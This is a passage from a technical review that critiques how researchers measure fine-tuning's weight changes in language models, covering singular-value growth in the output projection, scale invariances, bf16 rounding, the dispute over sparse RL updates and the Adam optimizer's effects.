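| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.395 | 0.986 | 0.999 |

In the distillations, the output projection grew by 36% to 41%, while every other type of matrix stayed within 5% of its old scale. The growth was also even across layers, with the factors in the 14B model having a standard deviation of only 0.0017. Dividing the output projection's factor by the value projection's, to allow for the slight shrinkage elsewhere in each model, gives 1.42, 1.42, 1.42 and 1.41, all close to $\sqrt2$. The four models differ in size and learning rate and come from two families, so it seems unlikely that they share this ratio because reasoning requires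 it. A systematic rescaling during training or conversion would be a simpler explanation, though these figures can't show that it happened.

He and Cao's result is not independent support for Shao and Wu's. For any two matrices,

$$\|\Delta W\|_F\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\sigma_k^{\text{tuned}}-\sigma_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2}$$

so if the singular values grow by 40%, the matrix must move by at least 40% of its own norm, even if nothing rotates. The same calculation guarantees a movement of at most about 5% in the other matrices. A good part of the large change that Shao and Wu measured must therefore be this growth. Uniform growth would also shift the peak of the ratios from zero to about 0.4. It wouldn't split the peak in two, but Shao and Wu clipped the ratios to between −1 and 1, which can pile up outliers at the edges.

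*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that the singular values of the query, key and value projections barely changed after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That agrees with He and Cao's figures for these three matrices, but the comparison didn't include the output projection.

### Whether the growth matters

If the growth were responsible for the reasoning, removing it should remove the reasoning. He and Cao's conclusion that it is secondary rests on an experiment in which they kept the tuned model's singular vectors and replaced its singular values with rescaled base values:

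$$W_{\text{tuned}}\;\leftarrow\;U_{\text{tuned}}\,(\alpha'\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,V_{\text{tuned}}^{\top}$$

Here the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the left and right singular vectors, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. The models mostly did as well as before or better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MATH-500. The average number of tokens per answer is in brackets.

| R1 distillation | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, replaced | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, replaced |
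|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 62.9 (540) | 69.5 (427) | 32.7 (912) | 41.5 (865) |
| Qwen 7B | 62.7 (729) | 72.3 (451) | 47.6 (795) | 53.7 (726) |
| Llama 8B | 60.2 (627) | 68.7 (651) | 32.7 (931) | 29.7 (970) |
| Qwen 14B | 70.6 (583) | 79.5 (411) | 53.1 (898) | 52.3 (847) |

The conclusion doesn't follow for the output projection because of how He and Cao chose $\alpha'$. They rounded each average growth factor to one decimal place, which gave 1.4 for the output projection in all four distillations and 1.0 for every other matrix. The replacement therefore kept the output projection's growth, and slightly increased it in the 1.5B model. The experiment does show that the models can do without the small changes in scale in the other matrices and the small departures from uniform growth.

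The scores are also hard to interpret. He and Cao cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, less than a tenth of the 1.5B distillation's average on AIME, and for MATH-500 they told the models to keep their thinking as short as possible. The distillation averaged 912 tokens on MATH-500, which suggests that many of its answers never finished. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, it scored 7.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

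Under such a limit, a change that shortens answers can raise the score without improving the reasoning. In another of He and Cao's experiments, replacing the MLP matrices of the 1.5B distillation with an approximation raised its MATH-500 score from 32.7 to 53.6, while its answers shrank from 912 to 692 tokens. The approximation is unlikely to have made the model so much better at maths. Shorter answers don't explain every gain, though, since the Llama model improved on GSM8K while writing slightly more.

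He and Cao ran one check with $\alpha'$ set to 1 everywhere, which removes the output projection's growth, but they measured its effect on attention, not accuracy. For several sample questions, they used the entropy $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$ to measure how evenly each head spreads its attention just before the first token of the answer. Shrinking the output projection in this way hardly changed the entropy in the Qwen models but raised it in the Llama reasoning model.

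He and Cao compare the scaling to a temperature, a number that makes the softmax in attention sharper or flatter. The comparison fits the query and key projections, because their scale multiplies the scores inside the softmax. But the output projection acts after the softmax, which is also where their derivation places it. Multiplying it by 1.4 makes the attention block's contribution to the residual stream 1.4 times as large relative to the MLP's. This affects the sharpness of attention only indirectly, in later layers.

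To test whether the growth matters, one could divide the tuned output projections by 1.4, let the model generate enough tokens to finish its answers, and measure accuracy. One could also do the reverse and multiply the base model's output projections by 1.4. He and Cao suggest starting from such a model to speed up reasoning training, but present this as speculation.

### Whether the rotation matters

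He and Cao's case for the rotation starts from their finding that the left and right singular vectors of each matrix rotate almost identically, so that

$$W_{\text{tuned}}\approx (U_{\text{base}}Q)\,(\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}Q)^{\top}$$

with the same rotation $Q$ on both sides. To test its importance, they put the base model's singular vectors back on one side of each attention matrix and left the tuned ones on the other. The models produced gibberish and scored 0% on everything. When they computed the missing vectors from the rotation on the other side, most of the performance returned.

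The collapse is dramatic, but it doesn't show that the rotation carries what the model learned. In the 2×2 example, combining the rotated matrix's left vectors and singular values with the base matrix's right vectors gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}2.83&2.83\\-1.41&1.41\end{bmatrix}$$

The base and rotated matrices are 2 apart, but this hybrid is 3.4 from each of them. No training produced it, and there's no reason to expect a model made of such matrices to work. The signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ are also arbitrary, since reversing both leaves the matrix unchanged. A hybrid takes one from each model, so their signs may not match, which can make the hybrid worse.

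The shared rotation itself is less surprising than it looks. Let $e_{kl}=u_k^{\top}\,\Delta W\,v_l$. For a small change, to a first approximation, the amount of direction $l$ that gets mixed into direction $k$ is

$$\text{left: }\frac{\sigma_k e_{lk}+\sigma_l e_{kl}}{\sigma_k^2-\sigma_l^2},\qquad \text{right: }\frac{\sigma_l e_{lk}+\sigma_k e_{kl}}{\sigma_k^2-\sigma_l^2}$$

and the gap between them is $(e_{lk}-e_{kl})/(\sigma_k+\sigma_l)$. When two singular values are close together, as they often are in a matrix with thousands of them, $\sigma_k^2-\sigma_l^2$ is tiny and both rotations can be large. The gap stays small regardless. Nearly equal rotations are thus what one would expect from almost any modest change to a matrix, including random noise. This also fits He and Cao's finding that the pattern appears in instruction-tuned models, models trained by reinforcement learning and a medical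 model, but not between two separately pretrained models.

He and Cao's experiments changed the singular vectors on one side at a time. A fairer test would restore the base model's singular vectors on both sides and keep the tuned singular values. If the reasoning disappeared, something in the rotation would be necessary for it.

### Rankings that disagree

Other studies put different components at the top.

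| Study | Models compared | Measure | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and Wu | Base model and R1 distillation | Frobenius norm | Output projection in five pairs of six |
| He and Cao | Base model and R1 distillation | Growth of singular values | Output projection |
| *PRISM* | Before and after reinforcement learning | Share of weights changed by more than 1% | Value and output projections |
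| *The Weight of Silence* | Before and after reinforcement learning on chess | Total change over 40 layers | Gate projection |
| *Regularization Through Reasoning* | Two adapters, trained with and without explanations | Frobenius norm, scaled to the largest | Query projection in 12 cases of 18 |

*PRISM* gives the output projection some support outside the R1 pairs. The value and output projections had the highest shares of weights that changed by more than 1%, at about 5.7% and 5.6% in Granite-3.3 and 8.5% and 7.2% in Nemotron-H. In the chess model, however, the gate projection's total change was 56.5 and the output projection's was 4.1. The two papers trained different models on different tasks, and they also measured change differently. *PRISM* counts the weights that passed the 1% threshold, so a weight that changed by 2% counts the same as one that doubled. The total used for the chess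 model favours large matrices, such as those of the MLP.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* looks like a more direct contradiction, since it also concerns the effect of written reasoning. Amazon researchers trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance, using six datasets. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns an adapter, a difference of the form $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For each of the 18 combinations of quality and dataset, they trained one adapter on ratings alone and another on ratings with explanations, then measured how far apart the two were.

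The paper calls the difference in the output projection relatively minor, but its own figures suggest that it belongs in the middle of the ranking. In each of the 18 cases, it was between 57% and 92% of the largest difference and exceeded the differences in the value and down projections.

More importantly, the paper compares two tuned models with each other. Writing $W_E$ for the weights after training with explanations and $W_N$ for those after training without,

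$$(W_E-W_{\text{base}})-(W_N-W_{\text{base}})=W_E-W_N$$

so anything that both runs changed in the same way cancels out. If every kind of fine-tuning moved the output projection a long way in the same direction, it would look large in Shao and Wu's test and small in this one.

The adapters also had rank 16, so each could change a matrix in at most 16 independent directions. Multiplying a whole matrix by 1.4 adds 0.4 times that matrix, which changes it in thousands of directions. The growth that He and Cao found therefore could not have appeared in these adapters, even if it would have helped. The adapters were also trained to rate conversations, from only 10,000 examples, rather than to solve hard problems at length. Both measurements can therefore be correct even though the query projection leads one ranking and the output projection leads the other.

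## How size, scale, outliers and number format distort the measurement

A component's place in such a ranking also depends on things that have little to do with what the model learned, such as the number of weights in its matrix and how the network divides scale between neighbouring matrices. A few weights that moved much further than the rest can affect it, as can the numerical precision of the stored weights.

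### Size

If fine-tuning moves every weight by about the same amount $\delta$, the difference for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has a norm of about $\delta\sqrt{mn}$. A large matrix therefore ranks above a small one even though its weights moved no further. This effect is considerable in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Matrix | Shape | Weights per layer | Norm if every weight moves by $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
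| Key or value projection | 5120 × 1024 | 5.2 million | 2,290 $\delta$ |
| Query or output projection | 5120 × 5120 | 26.2 million | 5,120 $\delta$ |
| Gate, up or down projection | 5120 × 27648 | 141.6 million | 11,898 $\delta$ |

Over 64 layers, these shapes give 1.7 billion weights in the output projections and 27.2 billion in the MLPs, which agrees with the parameter counts Shao and Wu list for their training runs.

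If the weights in both matrices moved equally far, the up projection's norm would be 2.3 times the output projection's. Shao and Wu found that the output projection's norm was at least twice as large as any MLP matrix's in the 32B pair, so it moved at least 4.6 times as far per weight. Correcting for size therefore strengthens their finding against the MLP. The correction also favors the output projection in the 1.5B pair, where an MLP matrix had the largest norm. Each MLP matrix there has 5.8 times as many weights as the output projection, so its weights moved less on average unless its norm was more than 2.4 times as large.

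The correction has the opposite effect when the output projection is compared with the key and value projections. A key projection has only a fifth as many weights, so if its difference had half the output projection's norm, it would have moved 1.12 times as far per weight. The twofold lead that Shao and Wu report at 32B therefore shows that the output projection moved further per weight than the query projection, which has the same shape, but not that it moved furthest per weight within the attention block.

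### Scale shared between matrices

Doubling the output projection and halving the value projection leaves the model's behaviour exactly as it was. A head's information passes through both matrices, with only a weighted average over tokens in between, so the two factors cancel:

$$(c\,W_O^h)(c^{-1}W_V^h)=W_O^hW_V^h$$

With $c=2$, the output projection's difference has the same norm as the original matrix, and the value projection's difference has half the norm of its original. A researcher who looked only at norms would report a large change in a model whose outputs are the same as before.

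Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the other pairs that can trade scale this way, including the query and key projections, which are multiplied together inside the softmax, and the up and down projections of the MLP, as long as the gate projection stays fixed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that each head can have its own factor, and that any bias (a constant that the layer adds to a projection's output) must change along with the weights. Query heads that share one value head must also share a factor.

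Scaling is the simplest case of a more general invariance. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that any invertible change of coordinates to the values leaves the attention output unchanged if the output projection undoes it, so the attention output determines only the product of the value and output projection matrices. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated these two projections in chosen layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in this way, without changing what the layers compute.

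The remedy is to compare products. For each head,

$$\Delta P_h = W_{O,\text{tuned}}^h W_{V,\text{tuned}}^h - W_{O,\text{base}}^h W_{V,\text{base}}^h$$

which is zero for any change that the two matrices cancel between them. In Qwen2.5-32B each product is a 5120 × 5120 matrix, but there is no need to write it out. Its norm follows from two small matrices, 128 × 128 in this model:

$$\|W_O^hW_V^h\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(W_O^{h\top}W_O^h)(W_V^hW_V^{h\top})\right]$$

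The norm of the difference follows in the same way if one stacks the base and tuned matrices side by side.

If one wants to keep the matrices separate, Kim's balancing procedure removes the scalar part of the ambiguity, but not rotations. It divides the larger matrix of a pair and multiplies the smaller by the same factor, chosen to make their norms equal. A value projection of norm 10 and an output projection of norm 40 both end up at 20. They also end up at 20 if the first is halved and the second doubled beforehand, which gives norms of 5 and 80. Kim devised the procedure to stabilize training, but one could also apply it to both models before subtracting.

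Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning particularly favours doubling one matrix and halving its partner, but the starting scale still matters because of how Adam, the usual optimizer, works. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so its steps are about as large as the learning rate whether the weight is large or small. The same step is a bigger relative change in a matrix of small weights. Two base models with identical behaviour can therefore produce different rankings after the same training, and can also end up with different abilities. Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a saved checkpoint of a 124-million-parameter model, which barely affected its loss initially. After further training, its perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) was 3.78 higher than that of an untouched copy.

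In the R1 distillations, the value projection shrank far too little to cancel the output projection's growth, so the attention block's contribution became larger. Multiplying the average growth factors that He and Cao report for the two matrices gives 1.29 for the 1.5B pair and between 1.34 and 1.40 for the other three.

But the weights alone can't show that this growth belongs to the output projection. The model would behave identically if its value projection had grown by 40% instead and its output projection were unchanged, so an explanation of its behavior can attribute the growth only to the two projections together.

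### Scale shared with normalization

The gains in the normalization layers can trade scale too. If $\hat x$ is the rescaled vector before the gains $g$ apply, the next matrix computes

$$W(g\odot\hat x)=\bigl(W\operatorname{diag}(g)\bigr)\hat x$$

so doubling the gains and halving every matrix that reads the result changes nothing. One should therefore multiply each column of the matrix by its gain in both models, then subtract.

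In the Qwen2.5 and Llama models, this correction applies to the query, key, value, gate and up projections, but not to the output and down projections, whose inputs come from inside the block. Leaving out the gains therefore misstates the change in only the first five types of matrix, which could move the output projection up or down the ranking. This matters in practice for the R1 pairs, because Shao and Wu report a substantial mismatch between the gains of the base and tuned models at sizes above 1.5B.

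Another harmless way to rescale the output projection, in a model with a separate output head, is to multiply the embeddings, the output projections and the down projections by the same number. Everything in the residual stream then grows by that factor, and normalization removes it. This can't account for the R1 distillations either, since He and Cao found that the down projections kept their scale to within 5%.

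### A few weights that dominate

One weight that moves by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared norm. A million weights that move by 0.0001 each add the same amount. A simple check is to estimate how many weights the norm effectively reflects:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum\Delta W_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum\Delta W_{ij}^4}$$

If $N$ weights move equally far, this gives $N$. If a matrix contains both the single large change and the million small ones, it gives about 4, which indicates that the norm is a poor guide to how far the typical weight moved. The median change is also useful because a few extreme weights hardly affect it.

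A large change in a few weights isn't necessarily an artefact, because a few weights can strongly affect a model's predictions. *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled outlying weights in the normalization layers of BERT, an early language model. These weights made up less than 0.001% of the model, but disabling them made its predictions much worse. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen normalization weights had almost no effect.

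Later researchers found individual "super weights" in larger models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set the weights on a published list to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so the choice of score strongly affects how important such weights appear. In five further models, zeroing weights chosen only for their large size had no measurable effect, so a large weight is not necessarily important.

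These experiments deleted weights, whereas fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so the results don't show that a small change to a super weight alters behaviour. They do make it unsafe to dismiss a component because its difference has a small norm, or to credit one because a few of its largest weights changed.

Outliers in the activations also distort the measurement, because the effect of a weight change depends on the size of its input. If column $j$ of a matrix changes by $\Delta W_{:,j}$, the matrix's output shifts by $\Delta W_{:,j}\,a_j$, where $a_j$ is the input to that column. When one input entry is typically 50 times as large as the others, a change to its column typically has 50 times the effect of an equally large change to another column. *Outlier Matters* (Qiyuan Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with reasoning models and found that the reasoning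 models produced larger and more extreme activations on identical inputs. In the 7B R1 distillation, outliers, defined as activations exceeding five times the mean, were rare but more common in the first and last layers than in the middle.

The output projection's growth can't fully explain this. Multiplying a matrix by 1.4 multiplies both its outputs and their mean by 1.4, so the share of outputs above five times the mean stays the same. The finding means that equal weight changes in different layers, or in different columns of one matrix, may have very unequal effects. Measuring the change in output on real inputs accounts for this, but the average change can depend mostly on a few extreme tokens, so the median over tokens is worth checking too.

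### Why the ratio plots might have two peaks

At least two ordinary mechanisms can produce the two peaks that Shao and Wu saw in the output projection's plot of $\Delta W_{ij}/W_{\text{base},ij}$.

Suppose that the base weights and the changes are independent, and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero. If the spread of the changes is $s$ times the spread of the weights, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The share of ratios beyond ±1 is

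$$P(|R|>1)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(s)$$

The ratio's distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean. Averaging the ratio over 26 million weights gives a result as erratic as the ratio for a single weight.

If Shao and Wu's clipping set every ratio above 1 to 1 and every ratio below −1 to −1, large numbers of ratios would pile up at those two values. The table shows the effect in a plot with 50 bars.

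| Spread of changes relative to weights | Ratios beyond ±1 | Height of each bar next to zero | Height of each end bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 12.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.3% | 25.6% |

At 0.1 the plot has one clear peak in the middle. By 0.5 that peak is barely visible next to the two at the edges. The changes in these rows differ only in size, so two peaks like these would add no information beyond the norm.

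The output projection is a good candidate for this effect, because in four of the R1 pairs its growth alone raises its relative change well past the point where the end bars become taller than the middle. Other matrices could have stayed below that point. Growth would also make the peaks uneven. If every weight grew by 40% and an independent change with $s=0.5$ were added, 22% of the ratios would exceed 1 and only 11% would fall below −1.

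Changes of nearly constant size also give two peaks, even without clipping. If every weight moves by exactly $c$, up or down at random, the ratio is $\pm c/|W_{\text{base},ij}|$, which is close to zero only for the few weights with very large base values. For normally distributed weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, the peaks lie at $\pm c/(\sigma\sqrt2)$. If $c=0.4\sigma$, the peaks are at ±0.28, and only about six ratios in 100,000 fall within 0.1 of zero.

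Adam makes this possible because its steps are roughly the same size for all weights. A weight that kept moving in one direction would move by the sum of the learning rates, however strong its gradient was. But the R1 distillations ran for at least 25,000 steps, so many weights would have changed direction repeatedly, and their total movements would vary. Clipping seems the more likely cause, but neither explanation is established. For instance, if the plotting software discarded the extreme ratios instead of moving them to the edges, clipping would produce no peaks.

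Peaks exactly at ±1 would suggest clipping, while peaks closer to zero would not. A better test would be to plot the changes without dividing them by the base weights. The two peaks would remain if the changes were constant in size, but disappear if dividing and clipping had created them.

### Rounding in bf16

Developers release most weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with 7 fraction bits. It has 128 possible values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.00012 near 0.02 and about 0.000015 near 0.002, and it is always about 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight. A weight that starts on one of these values must move at least halfway to the next, or roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its size, before the stored value changes.

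Updates in supervised training are often well above this threshold, but those in reinforcement learning often are not. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 3e-6. For a weight of 0.01, a typical Adam step was about 13 times too small to change the stored bf16 value. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in these models were large enough that a typical single step would leave their stored values unchanged. About 99% of the stored values stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient.

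Most training programs keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where steps too small to change the bf16 value add up until it changes. Without that copy, those steps are lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training directly in bf16 needs larger learning rates to make up for the lost steps.

Rounding doesn't affect all components equally. If two matrices receive equal steps, fewer stored values will change in the one with larger weights. The halved and doubled pair from earlier would show this too, since halving a matrix also halves the gaps between its possible values. A count of changed weights therefore partly reflects the base model's scale. The count in *PRISM* also leaves out every weight that moved by only one gap, because a bf16 weight has to move by two or three to pass the 1% threshold.

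Rounding to bf16 is especially likely to hide small changes in normalization gains, because they are often much larger than ordinary weights. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0078 apart. At a learning rate of 5e-7, a gain there would need nearly 8,000 steps in the same direction to get halfway to the next value and round up to it.

### The dispute over sparse updates

Rounding is central to a disagreement about how reinforcement learning changes a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training. They found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. The pattern held for seven training algorithms, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps. They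 concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest effectively untouched.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A fixed tolerance is a poor fit for bf16, as Zhu and Zhang's team showed with a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The weight passes about 134 possible bf16 values, but the tolerance counts it as unchanged. For any weight smaller than about 0.002, the tolerance ignores a move to the next bf16 value. The stored values of small weights change most easily, so the tolerance misses changes where they are most common. Mukherjee and colleagues also published figures for stricter tolerances, and for some models these differ greatly from the original figures.

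| Model and training algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Math-Shepherd), PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B Base, SimPO | 62.6% | 91.4% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than that, so the test checks whether the stored bits are identical. For released checkpoints, the fixed tolerance could only overstate how many weights stayed the same, because equal stored weights have a difference of zero and pass any tolerance. Zhu and colleagues argued that a fixed tolerance can also count unchanged weights as changed, but the two values in their example, 1024.001 and 1024.002, both become 1024 in bf16.

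With the corrected measure, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast that Mukherjee and colleagues reported therefore still holds, but is weaker. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from versions of the 1.5B R1 distillation that NVIDIA had trained unusually long. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning, and that more of them change as training goes on.

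The larger disagreement is about why these weights appear unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues thought that most of them had never received an update. Zhu and colleagues suspected that they had received updates too small to store. To test this, they raised the learning rate so that the hidden changes would exceed the rounding threshold, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite another team's finding that the sparsity mostly disappears when training uses 32-bit weights. Miahi and Belilovsky's finding of dense gradients also supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation.

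The learning-rate test is suggestive, but raising the learning rate changes the training itself as well as making its effects easier to see. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, rates above about 5e-6 made training unstable. A cleaner test would keep the training unchanged and examine the run's 32-bit copy of the weights. If nearly all the weights in that copy had changed, the subnetwork would be a product of the storage format.

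Rounding doesn't fully explain why weights look unchanged, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The 32-bit copy lets small steps accumulate, so a weight that still looks unchanged after thousands of steps can't have moved consistently in one direction. Something else must determine which weights visibly change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the training data matters more than the type of algorithm. Supervised training on correct answers the model wrote itself left 91% of the weights unchanged. Preference training on unfamiliar text, which most researchers would class with reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged.

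The learning rate alone may also explain some of the contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning. The 1.5B R1 distillation started at 1e-4, about a hundred times the rate in many reinforcement learning runs. At 1e-4, a single Adam step can change the stored value of a weight as large as about 0.026, and the median weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 0.018.

Rounding didn't erase the weight differences in the running case, though they may have other problems. Zhu and colleagues found that only 2.8% of the weights in the 1.5B distillation were identical to those of its base model.

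### When the stored change points elsewhere

When updates are small, rounding can change the direction of a weight difference as well as its size. Suppose training adds 0.00003 to two weights, one near 0.02 and the other near 0.0005. The larger weight rounds back to its old value while the smaller one keeps almost exactly the change it received, so the released model shows a change in only one of them.

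*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, a November 2026 study by Abacus.AI, measured how much of a weight update remains after it is stored in bf16. The researchers trained a small LoRA adapter to improve a 120-billion-parameter model's work as a coding agent, then added it to the model's bf16 weights. The median change was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, and only 2.6% of the stored weights changed. About a third of the update's norm remained. The cosine similarity between the trained change and the stored one was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees.

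The researchers had trained this adapter with the rounding in place so that it would learn changes that worked after storage. But an ordinary adapter, trained on the same data without the rounding, lost just as much of its norm and had a similarly low cosine. It also lost most of its benchmark improvement once they merged it. The rounding therefore affects performance as well as measurement, since the released model is not the one that training optimized.

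The storage format can affect which component appears to have changed most. The table gives the norm of the same adapter's change to three groups of weights, before storage and in two released formats. In the low-precision release, the attention and Mamba weights use an 8-bit format, and the shared experts use a 4-bit format.

| Component | As trained | Stored in bf16 | Stored in the low-precision release |
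|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba input projections | 0.0937 | 0.0301 | 0.0073 |
| Shared experts | 0.0742 | 0.0274 | 0 |
| Attention projections | 0.0293 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 |

In bf16, the measured change shrinks by about two thirds in all three groups, and their order stays the same. In the low-precision release, the shared experts fall from second place to last because none of their stored values changed. Anyone who subtracted the two low-precision checkpoints would conclude that training had not changed the shared experts, although it had changed them more than twice as much as the attention projections.

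## Why weights move where they do

A weight difference reflects more than what the model learned, even when it is recorded at full precision. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, affects how far each weight moves, and the base model's weights affect which of those changes become visible. Either can make a component stand out for reasons unrelated to the new ability.

### How Adam moves a weight

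A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so a weight with a gradient a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less. Adam takes the step

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all of a weight's gradients shrink a thousandfold, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together and the step stays the same. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, with the settings used for Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models, no step can exceed about 1.4 times the learning rate.

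How far a weight moves therefore depends mostly on how consistently its gradient points one way. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 313 steps, about as many as in Shao and Wu's training runs, a weight pushed the same way at every step moves 313 × 0.00001, or about 0.003. If the direction is random each time, the steps mostly cancel, and the weight typically moves √313 × 0.00001, or about 0.00018.

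For cases in between, let $r$ be the size of the average gradient divided by the gradient's root-mean-square size. After $N$ steps, the typical movement is roughly

$$|\Delta w|\approx\eta\sqrt{(rN)^2+(1-r^2)N}$$

| Consistency $r$ | Typical movement after 313 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00018 |
| 0.05 | 0.00024 |
| 0.2 | 0.00065 |
| 1 | 0.0031 |

So a 5120 × 5120 output projection that received only noise would still have a weight difference of norm 0.9. The R1 distillations ran for at least 25,000 steps. At a constant rate of 0.0001, where the 1.5B model started, noise alone would move a typical weight by about 0.016, close to the median weight of 0.018 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The rate fell during training, so the real figure must be lower, but noise could still account for a good part of the measured change. Noise would move the weights in every matrix by about the same amount, so it can't explain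 why the output projection moved furthest. A more consistent gradient could explain that, whether or not reasoning made it consistent.

Weight decay is one of three other training settings that affect the distances. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by the learning rate times a coefficient times the weight. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would shrink weights by 0.03% over the 313 steps, but by 12% over 25,000 steps at an average rate of 0.00005. This shrinkage adds to the norm of the weight difference without reflecting anything in the data. Weight decay can't account for the output projection's growth in the R1 distillations, because it only makes weights smaller.

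Gradient clipping scales down all gradients by the same factor when their combined norm exceeds a limit. Adam cancels any constant rescaling, so clipping mainly reduces the influence of unusual batches. Mukherjee and colleagues found that clipping had little effect on how many weights changed. Learning rates set separately for each component matter more, because doubling a component's rate roughly doubles its movement. DeepSeek lists only one initial rate for each distillation.

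### The same training with another optimizer

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues later trained the same models on the same data with different optimizers (*Do We Need Adam?*, 2026). AdamW is Adam with weight decay, RMSProp keeps Adam's division but not its averaging of gradients, and SGD with momentum keeps the averaging but not the division. The table gives their results for reinforcement learning on maths with Qwen3-8B, with scores averaged over six benchmarks.

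| Optimizer | Divides by recent gradient size | Weights changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | 8.7% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 13.5% | 71.1 |
| SGD with momentum | No | 0.01% | 67.3 |
| SGD | No | 0.01% | 70.0 |

AdamW changed hundreds of times as many weights as SGD to reach about the same score. The exact shares are doubtful, because the count again uses the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. But AdamW's division clearly causes the gap, probably because it enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise hide. Most of the weights that changed under AdamW evidently didn't need to change for a model to reach that score.

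The experiment didn't rank components by how much they changed. Such a ranking would probably also depend on the optimizer, since SGD moves a component furthest where gradients are large, and Adam where they are consistent.

### Different runs, overlapping changes

Zhu and colleagues examined which weights changed in five models that various developers had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the 1.5B R1 distillation. The runs used different algorithms, and their data ranged from maths or code alone to a broad mixture. For each pair of runs, Zhu and colleagues computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one.

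The average overlap for the output projection in the model's 13th block was 0.55, compared with 0.37 expected by chance. If the runs changed equal numbers of weights, these figures mean that each run changed about 54% of the matrix, and a weight that changed in one run had a 71% chance of having changed in another. The other six types of matrix had overlaps between 0.58 and 0.60, compared with chance levels of 0.41 to 0.47. Two of the five models are versions of the same NVIDIA model, so the runs may not be fully independent.

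The changed weights formed stripes along rows in the query, key and value projections and along columns in the output projection. Each stripe corresponds to one entry of the vectors inside an attention head. In a run that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves, the rows and columns with the most changed weights at step 240 still had the most at step 1,200, although many more weights had changed by then. Similar stripes appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

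Mukherjee and colleagues had found the same kind of overlap in 2025. When two runs differed only in their random seed, 61% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 23% by chance. In the reverse direction, the overlap was 33%, compared with 13% by chance.

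But runs that change the same weights don't necessarily change them in the same way. *Sparsity Curse* compared two maths models trained from the 1.5B R1 distillation, and two trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Within each pair, the cosine similarity between the two runs' weight differences was close to zero in nearly every layer.

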